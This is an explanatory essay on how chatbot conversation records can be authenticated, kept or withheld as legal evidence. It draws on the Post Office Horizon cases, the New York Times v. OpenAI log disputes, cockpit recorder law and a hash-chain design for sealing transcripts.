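EU law gives some technical records a legal advantage that the federal rules don't. Under the eIDAS Regulation, a qualified electronic timestamp carries a presumption that its date and time are accurate and that the data linked to it have not changed. A timestamp is qualified if it comes from a provider that national authorities supervise and list as trusted, and if it meets technical standards, including an accurate time source.

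The man could have computed the hash of his transcript on the day of the conversation and sent only the hash to a timestamping service. The service would have signed the hash together with the time, without seeing the text. Anyone who later claimed that the man wrote the transcript after falling ill would have to overcome the presumption. The presumption would not cover changes he made before computing the hash.

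A 2024 amendment added qualified electronic ledgers. A ledger is a sequence of records built to preserve their order and integrity, for example by linking each record to the previous one by its hash. Records in a qualified ledger are presumed to be in the correct chronological order and to have kept their integrity. The presumption does not cover whether the operator entered every message or whether the entries were true.

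Courts may not reject an ordinary timestamp or ledger merely because it is electronic or not qualified, but the party using it has to prove that it is reliable without the help of a legal presumption. In the US, a party would typically do this with a witness or a certificate under Rule 902.

### An edited screenshot

Suppose the man used his browser's developer tools to delete a sentence saying that bromide was only for cleaning, then took a screenshot to use as evidence. His testimony that the screenshot shows what he saw is enough for the judge to admit it under Rule 901(a). If an examiner had hashed the image that afternoon, the examiner could also truthfully certify that the copy in court was identical to the hashed image, because the edit came before the hash.

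OpenAI's best answer would be its own log, containing the missing sentence. If it had deleted the conversation before anyone could foresee a lawsuit, it would face no penalty under Rule 37(e) but would have lost the evidence that could clear it. It could still ask to examine his laptop for the original page, or question him about the rest of the conversation.

OpenAI might also want to show the jury how easily anyone can edit a web page. The committee's draft note on deepfakes cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how to fake a text message. The defence had not tried to connect the demonstration to the screenshots in that case. OpenAI would need a connection like that, perhaps a mismatch between the length of the answer and the layout of the page.

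The proposed Rule 901(c) would apply if the man had asked an AI image generator to make the same screenshot, but not if he had edited the page by hand, so the outcome could depend on his choice of software. The committee is considering whether the rule should cover all AI rather than only generative AI, but even the broader rule would not cover an ordinary browser's developer tools.

### A perfect copy of a false log

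Now suppose the screenshot is genuine and OpenAI's log is wrong. ChatGPT's server sent a health warning with the answer, and the log entry reads "warning displayed", but the man's old version of the app never displayed such warnings. An engineer exports the log, hashes it and correctly certifies that the copy in court is identical to the stored original.

The judge would probably admit the log, since it is what OpenAI says it is. Rule 902(13) requires the logging system to produce an accurate result, and the man could object that it did not. If OpenAI relied on the business-records exception, he could argue that its method of recording warnings was untrustworthy. But he would need evidence, and OpenAI would hold much of it, such as bug reports and the app's version history. In an English court, he would also have to overcome a presumption that the computer was working properly, a presumption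 that contributed to the Post Office Horizon scandal.

The man would do better to compare the log with outside evidence than to look for signs of tampering. His expert could install the old version of the app, send a message that should trigger the warning, and film the screen. If the log again recorded "warning displayed" but no warning appeared, the jury would have good reason to believe him, even though every hash matched.

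## The Post Office Horizon cases

The Post Office used computer records to prosecute hundreds of people who ran British post offices. The man with the disputed warning could reinstall the old app and film what it did, but these people had no comparable way to test the records.

Self-employed sub-postmasters run most of the UK's post office branches under contract with the Post Office, a state-owned company. From 1999 the Post Office moved them onto Horizon, a till and accounting system that the technology company Fujitsu supplied and operated.

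### How a shortfall became a conviction

Horizon recorded each sale, pension payment, bank deposit and delivery of cash at a branch. It used these entries to calculate how much cash and stock the branch should have. At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted what was there and entered the total. If Horizon's figure was £30,000 and the count came to £27,000, the branch had an apparent shortfall of £3,000. A theft, a miscounted delivery or a bug that entered one transaction twice could each produce the same shortfall.

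The Post Office generally told the sub-postmaster to pay the difference. The screen had no option to dispute it, so the sub-postmaster could object only by phoning a helpline, and had to pay or agree to pay later before starting the next period. Some who couldn't pay entered a false count that matched Horizon's figure. This exposed them to a charge of false accounting, even if no money had gone missing.

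The Post Office charged Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, with stealing about £36,000. In 2007 she pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Post Office did not pursue the theft charge, for which its own investigator had found no evidence. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury examined Horizon's figures. Seema Misra denied stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey, but a jury convicted her in 2010 and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Post Office also sued people, including Lee Castleton, who defended himself because he could not afford a lawyer. He lost a claim for about £26,000 and went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay about £321,000 in costs as well.

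Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office brought about 700 of the cases itself, since English law allows private prosecutions. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Hamilton's and Misra's. In May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the others by statute, without examining each case, so the total may include some people who did steal. The statute did not cover prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions, which brought benefit fraud cases against about 100 sub-postmasters, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

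### The records that Fujitsu held

Several sets of records could have helped to explain a shortfall, but the sub-postmaster could see only one of them.

| Record | What it could show | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports at the branch | Transactions from the past 42 days, later 60 | The sub-postmaster |
| Audit store | Detailed transactions over several years | Fujitsu, and the Post Office on request |
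| Known Error Log | Bugs, their symptoms and temporary fixes | Fujitsu |
| Incident records | What support staff found and did about a reported fault | Fujitsu |
| Access logs | When staff with special permissions logged on | Fujitsu |

The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu allowed it about 720 requests a year for extracts from the audit store, each covering up to a month at one branch. With roughly 12,000 branches, the allowance covered about 0.5% of the 144,000 branch-months in a year. A prosecution over two years of shortfalls could use up 24 requests.

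The Post Office often did not request the audit data. Its staff normally relied on summary reports from other systems to decide whether a sub-postmaster owed money. When the Court of Appeal reviewed the convictions in 2021, it noted in case after case that nobody appeared to have obtained the audit data for the prosecution. Sub-postmasters could not request it themselves, and by the time one of them faced charges, the branch's own reports no longer went back far enough to show how the shortfall began.

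Complaints did not always lead to an investigation. The Post Office promised the MP of Pam Stubbs, another sub-postmaster, a full inquiry, but she never saw the results. In the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation*, a judge said the promised inquiry seemed to have consisted only of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

The defence could have used the Known Error Log to check whether other branches had reported the same symptoms, but few defendants knew it existed. In 2013 the Post Office began holding weekly calls about problems with Horizon. That August, Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the company, wrote that he had heard of an instruction to shred the minutes. He warned that the company had a duty to record and keep such information.

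### What the High Court found in 2019

A group of 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, the parties agreed that the court should decide questions about how Horizon worked and how reliable it was. Mr Justice Fraser answered them in the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), which lawyers call the Horizon Issues judgment. The sub-postmasters won, and their barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), concluded from the case in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that a party needs a realistic case with careful expert evidence.

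Fraser found that bugs could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. He held that the original Horizon was not remotely robust. The online version that replaced it in 2010 was only slightly better, but a version from 2017 was much more reliable.

The Dalmellington bug is named after a Scottish branch where a sub-postmaster tried to transfer £8,000 to a smaller branch in 2015. The screen appeared to freeze, and each further key press recorded the transfer again. Horizon entered £8,000 four times, a total of £32,000, which made the branch appear £24,000 short. Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 similar incidents at 88 branches over about five years. The Post Office or the branch had corrected most of them, but the fault had lasted for years before anyone counted its effects.

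Another bug could hide a discrepancy from the branch while the Post Office's central system still showed it. Post Office and Fujitsu staff met in 2010 to discuss fixes for the branches it had affected. One option was for Fujitsu to change the branch's figure directly, but staff warned in a note of the meeting that this could lead to questions about tampering. They also recorded a concern that the bug could affect legal cases in which sub-postmasters were disputing Horizon's data. The jury at Misra's trial that autumn did not hear about this bug.

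For years the Post Office publicly denied that anyone could alter a branch's data remotely. Richard Roll, who had worked for Fujitsu in the early 2000s, told the court that support staff did so. A Fujitsu witness first disputed his account but later accepted much of it. Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete data in the original system without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. They could also make an inserted transaction seem to come from the branch's own counter. Until July 2015, the logs for the staff with the widest permissions recorded when they logged on and off but not what they changed, so nobody could use those logs to show that a particular branch's data had not been altered.

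The Post Office relied on the audit store as a secure record for checking everything else. But protecting data in the store could not correct errors that arose before the data got there. Fraser found that Horizon's controls had not made it extremely unlikely that the central record would differ from what the sub-postmaster had entered. The store was also of little use in disputes where the Post Office had not consulted it.

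The judgment did not establish what caused each claimant's shortfall. The Post Office settled the case for £57.75 million in December 2019, before any trial of the individual losses.

### The presumption that the computer was working

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 restricted the use of computer records in English courts. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a party offering a computer record as proof of a fact had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use of the computer had made the record inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the record's accuracy.

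In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It thought most computer errors were either easy to spot or caused by someone entering wrong data. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and Computer Weekly has reported that the Post Office supported the change. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it may not have been. If the defence produces such evidence, whoever relies on the record must prove that the computer was working properly.

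The prosecution still has to prove guilt, but a sub-postmaster who wanted to challenge Horizon needed evidence of a fault before the prosecution had to prove that there was none. Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* adds that sub-postmasters were not IT experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to find faults. Under the US authentication rules, the party offering the record has the initial burden instead, though it is light.

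It is difficult to say how many convictions the presumption caused. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known sub-postmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. It may still have influenced lawyers' advice on whether to plead guilty. The Post Office had a separate duty to disclose evidence that could help the defence, and its failure to do so was central to the Court of Appeal's decision in 2021.

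Keeping section 69 might not have prevented the scandal. Long after its repeal, Fujitsu employees used similar wording in their witness statements, saying that to the best of their knowledge the computer had been operating properly. A requirement that a company can satisfy with a standard paragraph does little to reveal bugs. An effective requirement would have to make the company produce its error records or let an expert examine them.

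### Attempts to change the presumption

Between January and April 2025, the government asked for views on the presumption. The Ministry of Justice proposed that any reform should apply to evidence generated by software, including accounting systems and AI, but not to material that a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. A chatbot transcript does not fit neatly into either category, because software generates the assistant's answer but only captures the user's question.

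The main argument for keeping the presumption is the burden that removing it would place on prosecutors. The ministry warned that section 69, if Parliament simply restored it, could now apply to everything from a bank's accounting software to text messages and social media posts. Prosecutors might need a witness for each system in thousands of routine driving cases. The previous government had also argued that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, according to a passage quoted by Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary debates. Baroness Kidron replied that the prevalence of such evidence makes it more important for the law to test it.

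Probable Futures, an academic project that supports reform, acknowledged in a response to the ministry that expertise and training for judges can be expensive. It asked the government to budget for them and to keep reviewing how any changes worked. In *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), the law reform charity JUSTICE supported an amendment that set conditions for admitting computer evidence. Baroness Chakrabarti proposed the amendment, which would have restored section 69, but withdrew it in February 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

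In March she proposed a more selective rule. The text on Parallel Parliament would let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Uncontested breathalyser readings would need no extra proof. But the rule's effect would depend on what counts as a reasonable challenge. If a court required a defendant to identify a specific bug, a sub-postmaster without access to the Known Error Log would be no better off.

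In the same debate, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, described a letter in which the minister compared other countries' rules. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal tests, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Arbuthnot argued that these countries' criminal courts still functioned. This is some evidence against the worst predictions about the burden of such rules, but the brief descriptions don't show how strictly courts apply them.

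Chakrabarti withdrew the second amendment too, after the minister offered to deal with the problem through court procedure. In May 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of making parties prove in every case that a computer worked. According to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), the committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. Its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) says the rules are meant to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, which is a much smaller change than abolishing the presumption.

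The next set of rules, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect in October, did not include the draft. The procedure rules apply only to criminal trials in any case, so a reform limited to them would not help someone in Castleton's position, or most people who sue over a chatbot's advice.

### What the other side needs besides the entries

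During the March debate, Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer error could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence, Parallel Parliament reports. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that when he first raised concerns about Capture, an accounting program that some branches used before Horizon, the Post Office said it had no information on it. Campaigners had to piece together how the program worked, helped by people who came forward. Access also has to come early enough to be useful. A right to request a conversation with an AI assistant would similarly be of little use if the provider had already deleted it, or if only the provider could choose which parts to retrieve.

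An accountant would be suspicious of four identical transfers of £8,000 in quick succession, but could not tell from the entries alone whether the sub-postmaster or the software had repeated the transfer. A known-error record describing the frozen screen would suggest that the software had. The equivalent for an assistant might be a report of a bug that, on certain dates, caused the app to save an answer it had failed to display. The report would need to identify the affected versions so that a user could check whether the bug was present during the disputed conversation.

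A provider's employees may have legitimate reasons to alter stored data, such as repairing a damaged conversation or removing someone's personal details, so each change should be recorded under the employee's own identity, with the time, the reason, and the data before and after. Fujitsu's logon records lacked most of this. Hashing the branch data would not have made up for these missing details if staff could insert a false transaction before the system computed the hash. A sub-postmaster would have had a better chance of exposing such a transaction with an independent record of the day's business, such as a bank's record of the same deposits.

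## How long conversations are kept and who may read them

The sub-postmasters would have been better off if Fujitsu had kept fuller records and let them read them. Doing the same for AI assistants puts users' privacy at risk, because the logs contain what people typed in private, and most of those people will never have a dispute. A copyright lawsuit against OpenAI has tested how courts weigh that privacy risk, although the users whose chats are at stake are not parties to it.

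The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organizations have since brought similar cases. They allege that OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces them. OpenAI's defense is fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. ChatGPT's logs could show how often it reproduces articles, so the news organizations wanted OpenAI to keep the logs and hand them over.

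### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles the case's disputes over evidence, refused to make OpenAI keep every log. She asked whether it could instead separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI pointed to its users' wishes and the many privacy laws that provide for deletion. According to Wang's *Order* (2025), OpenAI still didn't say in its later replies whether it would set those chats aside without a court order. On 13 May 2025 she ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

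VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* quotes a user who was shocked to learn that deleted chats were "being saved to be investigated by a judge". In June Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, declined to overturn the order to preserve them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports his view that a court could infer that some users delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If those users delete more often than others, the surviving chats would understate the infringement. OpenAI also had to keep chats that people had deleted about private matters such as an illness or a divorce.

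OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025 (Lightcap, 2025, *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*). OpenAI kept some data from April to September 2025, but only a small legal and security team could open it. OpenAI no longer had to keep any conversations from the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

### Twenty million conversations

OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the Times demanded 1.4 billion chats in May 2025. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), the news organizations asked for 120 million chats when negotiating over a sample and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the sample as random consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024.

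That October OpenAI changed its position, proposing to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. On 7 November Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and on 2 December she refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). She also ordered it to give the same logs to the authors suing it in a related class action, according to OpenAI (2025). Stein upheld her rulings on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. That standard did not require him to agree with her on every point.

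In its November objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that by the plaintiffs' own admission only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million chats, or 200 to 1,200, might support their claim that ChatGPT recites articles word for word. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "a pretext". Wang held that the other chats mattered too, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with news articles, which affects the fair use defence. A complete random sample also lets an expert estimate how often something happens across all chats. If OpenAI had picked the chats with its own search, the plaintiffs would have had to trust that search.

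Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but he thought three safeguards protected them well enough: the reduced number of chats, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the logs. He also contrasted ChatGPT users, who "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, with people whose calls the government had wiretapped. Law professor Matthew Sag warned against overdramatizing the order, since the plaintiffs would analyse the chats rather than publish them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. Sag also expected similar demands in lawsuits over psychological harm caused by chatbots.

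Removing names doesn't always hide a person, because someone who describes a rare disease and a small town may be easy to find. Removing too much can make a log useless. In a later motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) said that OpenAI first delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. That is about 950 per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. Bloomberg Law reported in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) that in March she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text.

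### The request to punish OpenAI

On 9 July 2026 the news organizations asked the court to sanction OpenAI. One of their lawyers, Steven Lieberman, accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*).

The News Plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of hiding its search tools. In May 2025 OpenAI engineer Vincent Monaco told the court in a sworn statement that the company had no way to search a large set of chats for specific content and would have to build one. The plaintiffs say OpenAI had already developed such tools in an internal project called Giraffe and held a searchable set of 78 million de-identified chats. They say Monaco admitted this when they questioned him again in April 2026. Much of his testimony is blacked out in the public copy of their motion, so outsiders can't judge how directly he contradicted his earlier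 statement.

The accusation that OpenAI destroyed evidence is partly about how it stores chats. OpenAI keeps chats in searchable tables for about 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. The motion alleges that after the Times sued, OpenAI deleted billions of chats and compressed tens of billions more. Compressed chats still exist, but someone has to retrieve and unpack them before searching, which can be expensive enough to cause a new dispute over whether the search is worthwhile.

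The more serious allegation is that deletions continued after Wang's order of May 2025. More than a million chats chosen for the sample disappeared before OpenAI produced it, and OpenAI substituted others. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. The news organizations argue that these substitutions skewed the sample because the lost chats differed from the rest, leaving too few chats in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web.

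The news organizations want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, find that the full logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying, and tell the jury so. They also want their costs. The harshest measures under Rule 37(e) require proof of intent, but the news organizations also rely on Rule 37(b), which covers disobeying a court order and whose text does not mention intent.

OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. OpenAI also described the conduct as routine in a heavily contested case, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). There is no reported ruling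 on the motion. The court had also not decided the fair use question by early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

### The Times's own AI logs

OpenAI and Microsoft made a similar demand of the Times, asking for every prompt and answer from ChatExplorer, an internal tool that Times employees use to reach OpenAI's models. OpenAI also alleged that the Times had failed to keep about five months of these logs, from November 2023 to March 2024, and wanted to question a witness about the gap.

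In *Opinion & Order Re*, Wang (2025) refused both requests in September. She held that fair use depends on what OpenAI did with the Times's articles, so it didn't matter how journalists used ChatGPT. The Times can't infringe its own copyright or take customers from itself. It had already disclosed that its staff used the models, and the companies had not shown why they also needed the content of each chat.

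Cost was a further reason. The Times said it would have to review more than 80,000 entries. According to Susskind's *Discoverability of AI Data* (2026), an article for the Clark County Bar in Nevada, Wang estimated that checking them for privileged material, such as legal advice, would alone take over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million. *Magistrate Judge Won’t Order Production Of NYT’s AI Chat Usage* (Mealey's, 2025) instead gives figures of nearly $1 million and three months.

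Susskind's figures work out at about a minute and $12.50 per entry. At that price, reviewing 20 million ChatGPT conversations would cost $250 million, even if each were one entry long. OpenAI could produce that many because software redacted them. The Times would have had lawyers check every entry for the newspaper's own secrets. The ChatGPT users had no lawyers in the case, and most had no way of knowing whether the sample included them.

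The two rulings are consistent on relevance, because the ChatGPT logs may contain the alleged copying and the Times's logs probably don't. But a company that wants an individual's chats could use the same cost argument against producing its own records. That argument would be weak for a single conversation, which a lawyer could read in minutes.

### What providers keep now

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives the current terms for consumers. The table's terms for business customers come from Lightcap.

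| Type of conversation | How long OpenAI keeps it |
|---|---|
| Saved or archived chat | Until the user deletes it |
| Deleted chat | Up to 30 more days |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days, for safety purposes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu | The organization decides; up to 30 days after deletion |
| API, through which other businesses use the models | 30 days in OpenAI's logs |
| API with zero data retention | Never logged |

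OpenAI may keep deleted chats longer for security or legal reasons. It may also keep a deleted chat that it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account. A de-identified chat could be useful to researchers but would be little help to the user in a dispute, because OpenAI may no longer be able to tell whose chat it was. OpenAI says its support staff can't restore a deleted chat.

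Terms that Anthropic introduced in 2025 let it keep chats with its assistant Claude for up to five years if the user allowed it to train models on them. Under its terms for Gemini that year, Google deleted chats after 18 months by default, but once its human reviewers had seen a chat, Google could keep it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it.

A user who wants evidence therefore has to avoid deleting the chat, and a user who talks to another company's chatbot depends on that company to keep a log. If an airline's chatbot ran on an API with zero data retention, the airline would have the only log. If the man with bromism had used a temporary chat, OpenAI's copy would probably have disappeared before he reached the hospital.

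### The privacy argument for keeping less

People who want providers to keep fewer conversations can argue that the chats are intimate, that thieves could steal them, that police and litigants can demand them, that users who know this will hold back, and that people have a right to have their data erased. Each concern has some force, but each could be partly addressed in a way that would still leave evidence for a dispute.

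Conversations with chatbots can be intimate. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* describes a teenager who sued social media companies over harm to his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a question about what his father meant by a remark about a possible million-dollar settlement. Mike Morgan, a partner at the law firm Morgan & Morgan, said a 15-year-old may tell a chatbot things he would not tell a parent or therapist.

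One answer is local custody, storing the conversation only on the user's own device. The provider would still process each message to answer it, but would not keep the messages. Police could still get the chats by searching the user's phone, which is how they often find them. The user could also lose or edit the evidence. The estate of Suzanne Adams would have had to rely on whatever her son left on his devices.

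Short retention limits the damage from a breach. If people use an assistant at a steady rate, a thief who copies a 30-day store gets about 3% of what a three-year store would contain. But disputes often start more than 30 days after the conversation. Jake Moffatt, for example, sent Air Canada the screenshot about three months after the chat.

Demands for chat records are rare but growing. TechSpot reports that The Washington Post found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years, and that many more probably never become public. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. The company may also contact the police itself. In Florida, it alerted the FBI to a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend, and he later pleaded guilty.

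A provider could lock its logs and release a conversation only when there is a dispute about it. For example, it could encrypt each log so that opening it needs one key from the provider and another from an independent body. Employees then couldn't browse the logs, and a demand for millions of them would be harder to meet. Deciding what counts as a dispute is difficult. Accepting any court order would give users little protection against the police, but people harmed by a user couldn't get the log if only that user could open it.

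OpenAI's Sam Altman has proposed going further with an "AI privilege", comparing a conversation with an AI to one with a lawyer or doctor. A legal privilege lets a person keep certain communications out of court or waive that protection, so a passenger like Moffatt could still use his own chat. When Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, OpenAI's defence relied on a chat by Frederick Riehl, who was not a party to the case. If the privilege belonged to Riehl, he might have been able to keep the chat out of court. A privilege without exceptions could also have prevented the unsealing of the Tumbler Ridge chats. Doctors' and therapists' privileges often have exceptions for danger to others or for patients who sue over their own health, and an AI privilege would need similar ones.

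There is less evidence that users hold back. VentureBeat reports that after the order to keep deleted chats, the software engineer Simon Willison wrote that paying customers might move to providers whose retention policies a court order couldn't override. OpenAI now says that more than a billion people use its models each week, so the order did not drive most people away. That number doesn't show whether users have stopped asking about an addiction or a violent partner.

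A provider could reassure such users by keeping only a hash of each conversation. Nobody can read a conversation from its hash, but someone can guess a short message, such as "I am pregnant", and check whether the hashes match. Mixing a long random value into each message before hashing prevents this, as long as the value stays secret. The provider could confirm that a user's transcript was genuine only if the user had kept both the text and the random value. If the user has deleted them, the hash proves only that a conversation existed. A later section explains how a sealed log can show such a deletion.

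In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data in many situations. Its principle of data minimisation also limits companies to the data they need for a stated purpose, so the possibility of a future lawsuit is a weak reason to keep everyone's chats forever. But the right to erasure has an exception for data that a company needs to bring or defend against a legal claim. Article 18 also lets people ask a company to keep data it no longer needs if they need it for a claim of their own. A user who suspects that an assistant's advice has hurt them could use this to stop a deletion if they ask in time.

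### How the law protects cockpit recordings

Airliners have long carried a cockpit voice recorder, which stores sound from the pilots' microphones and the cockpit and overwrites the oldest part as it goes. For years the US required airliners to keep only the last two hours. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the recorder, and it overwrote the sound of the accident. That May Congress required 25 hours of recording on new airliners within a year and on existing ones within six years.

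A longer cockpit recording contains more private talk, so limits on its use matter more. After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, takes the recorder. A small group listens to the recording and writes a transcript. The group can include experts from the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union. Under section 1114 of Title 49 of the US Code, the NTSB may not publish the audio. It must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports. Federal aviation rules bar the regulator from using the recording to fine pilots or take away their licences.

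Section 1154 sets similar limits in lawsuits. A party generally can't obtain the audio or the unpublished parts of the transcript. A judge may examine them in private, but may release more of the transcript only if the party could not get a fair trial with what is already public. To release the audio, the judge must find that even the additional transcript is not enough. The court must then limit its use to that case and keep it from people who don't need it.

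### Whether those rules would suit private chats

The neutral investigator may be the most useful feature for AI assistants. The NTSB has no money at stake when it decides which parts of a pilot's conversation are relevant. In the Times case, OpenAI decided what to redact from logs that might be used against it, and the plaintiffs had to fight over 19 billion redactions. Chatbots have no equivalent of the NTSB. A court could appoint an expert to do the same job in a single case, but the expert could not read 20 million conversations.

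Keeping only a short recording, as cockpit recorders and cars' crash-data recorders do, would work less well for AI conversations, because the harm from a conversation may take months to come to light. After an accident, airlines must keep the cockpit recording for at least 60 days. A provider could likewise preserve a conversation when a user complains, but only if it still had a copy.

Pilots also accept recording as a condition of a job that puts hundreds of lives at risk, and the recording stops when they leave the aircraft. People use assistants at home, often for the subjects they most want to keep private. Publishing a transcript instead of the audio keeps the public from hearing pilots' last moments, but a typed chat is already text. To protect the user's privacy, a court would have to withhold some of the words, which might remove context that one side needs.

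The restrictions on lawsuits would be harmful if legislators copied them unchanged. They exist partly so that pilots will speak freely and investigators can prevent future crashes. A provider that could withhold users' own chats from them would gain protection from claims about its advice. Users should not have to prove that they need their own words for a fair trial. That requirement makes more sense for an outsider such as the Adams estate. A judge could read the son's chats in private, release the parts that bear on the killing, and forbid the estate to publish the rest.

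## A system that seals conversations so that edits show

The New York Times could get ChatGPT logs from OpenAI through a court order, but it had no independent way to check that they were unaltered. *VCT* (2026), by Xing, Li and colleagues at Guangxi University in China, describes a design called Verifiable Conversation Transcript that would make such a check possible. The user and the provider would both sign a running summary of the user's conversations, so that neither could alter the record later without the other's help. The team published the design in June and has built a prototype, but has not tested it on a working service. Most of the design's parts are much older than chatbots, and the simplest is the hash chain.

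### A chain over four turns

Suppose the man with bromism and an assistant had a four-turn conversation, where each turn is a question and its answer. At the end of each turn, software computes a hash of the turn's text together with the previous turn's hash. For the first turn, it uses zeros in place of a previous hash. The hashes in the table are made up and shortened to four characters.

| Turn | Content | Previous turn's hash | This turn's hash |
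|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He asks what can replace chloride, and the assistant names bromide | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | He asks how people use it, and the assistant mentions hot tubs | 7c1e | b04d |
| 3 | He asks whether he can eat it, and the assistant warns him not to | b04d | 29fa |
| 4 | He asks where to buy it, and the assistant suggests a pool supplier | 29fa | e583 |

Someone then replaces the warning in turn 3 with an assurance that bromide is safe to eat. An examiner who hashes the new text together with b04d gets 61c7 instead of 29fa, so turn 3 fails the check. Turns 1 and 2 still pass, which shows that the edits begin at turn 3.

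The forger can try to hide the edit by replacing turn 3's hash, 29fa, with 61c7. Turn 4 then fails the check because it still lists 29fa as the previous hash. If the forger corrects that too, turn 4's own hash changes from e583 to 9d30. Once the forger updates that hash, all four turns pass.

A computer can make these repairs in a fraction of a second, so a hash chain doesn't protect against someone who holds the whole chain. To catch the forger, somebody else must have a copy of the last hash, e583, from before the edit. That person doesn't need a copy of the conversation, because e583 depends on every turn before it.

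The lodged hash would also expose a missing ending. If the forger deleted turn 4, the first three turns would still form a valid chain, and only someone who knew the chain should end in e583 could tell it was too short. No hash would reveal a turn that the software had never added to the chain.

### Giving the hash to someone else

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes how people could submit hashes without trusting whoever received them. It starts with a service that signs a document's hash together with the time and returns the result to the client as a certificate. The service doesn't have to store anything, but a dishonest one could help a client backdate a document.

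Their solution was to chain the certificates of different clients together. Each certificate contains the client's hash, the time, and details of the previous certificate. The service also tells each client who came next. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next client for theirs, which should contain the doubted hash, and then continue along the chain. To insert a backdated certificate, the service would have to change certificates that other clients already hold. It could still invent a chain of fake clients, but the chain would have to be longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

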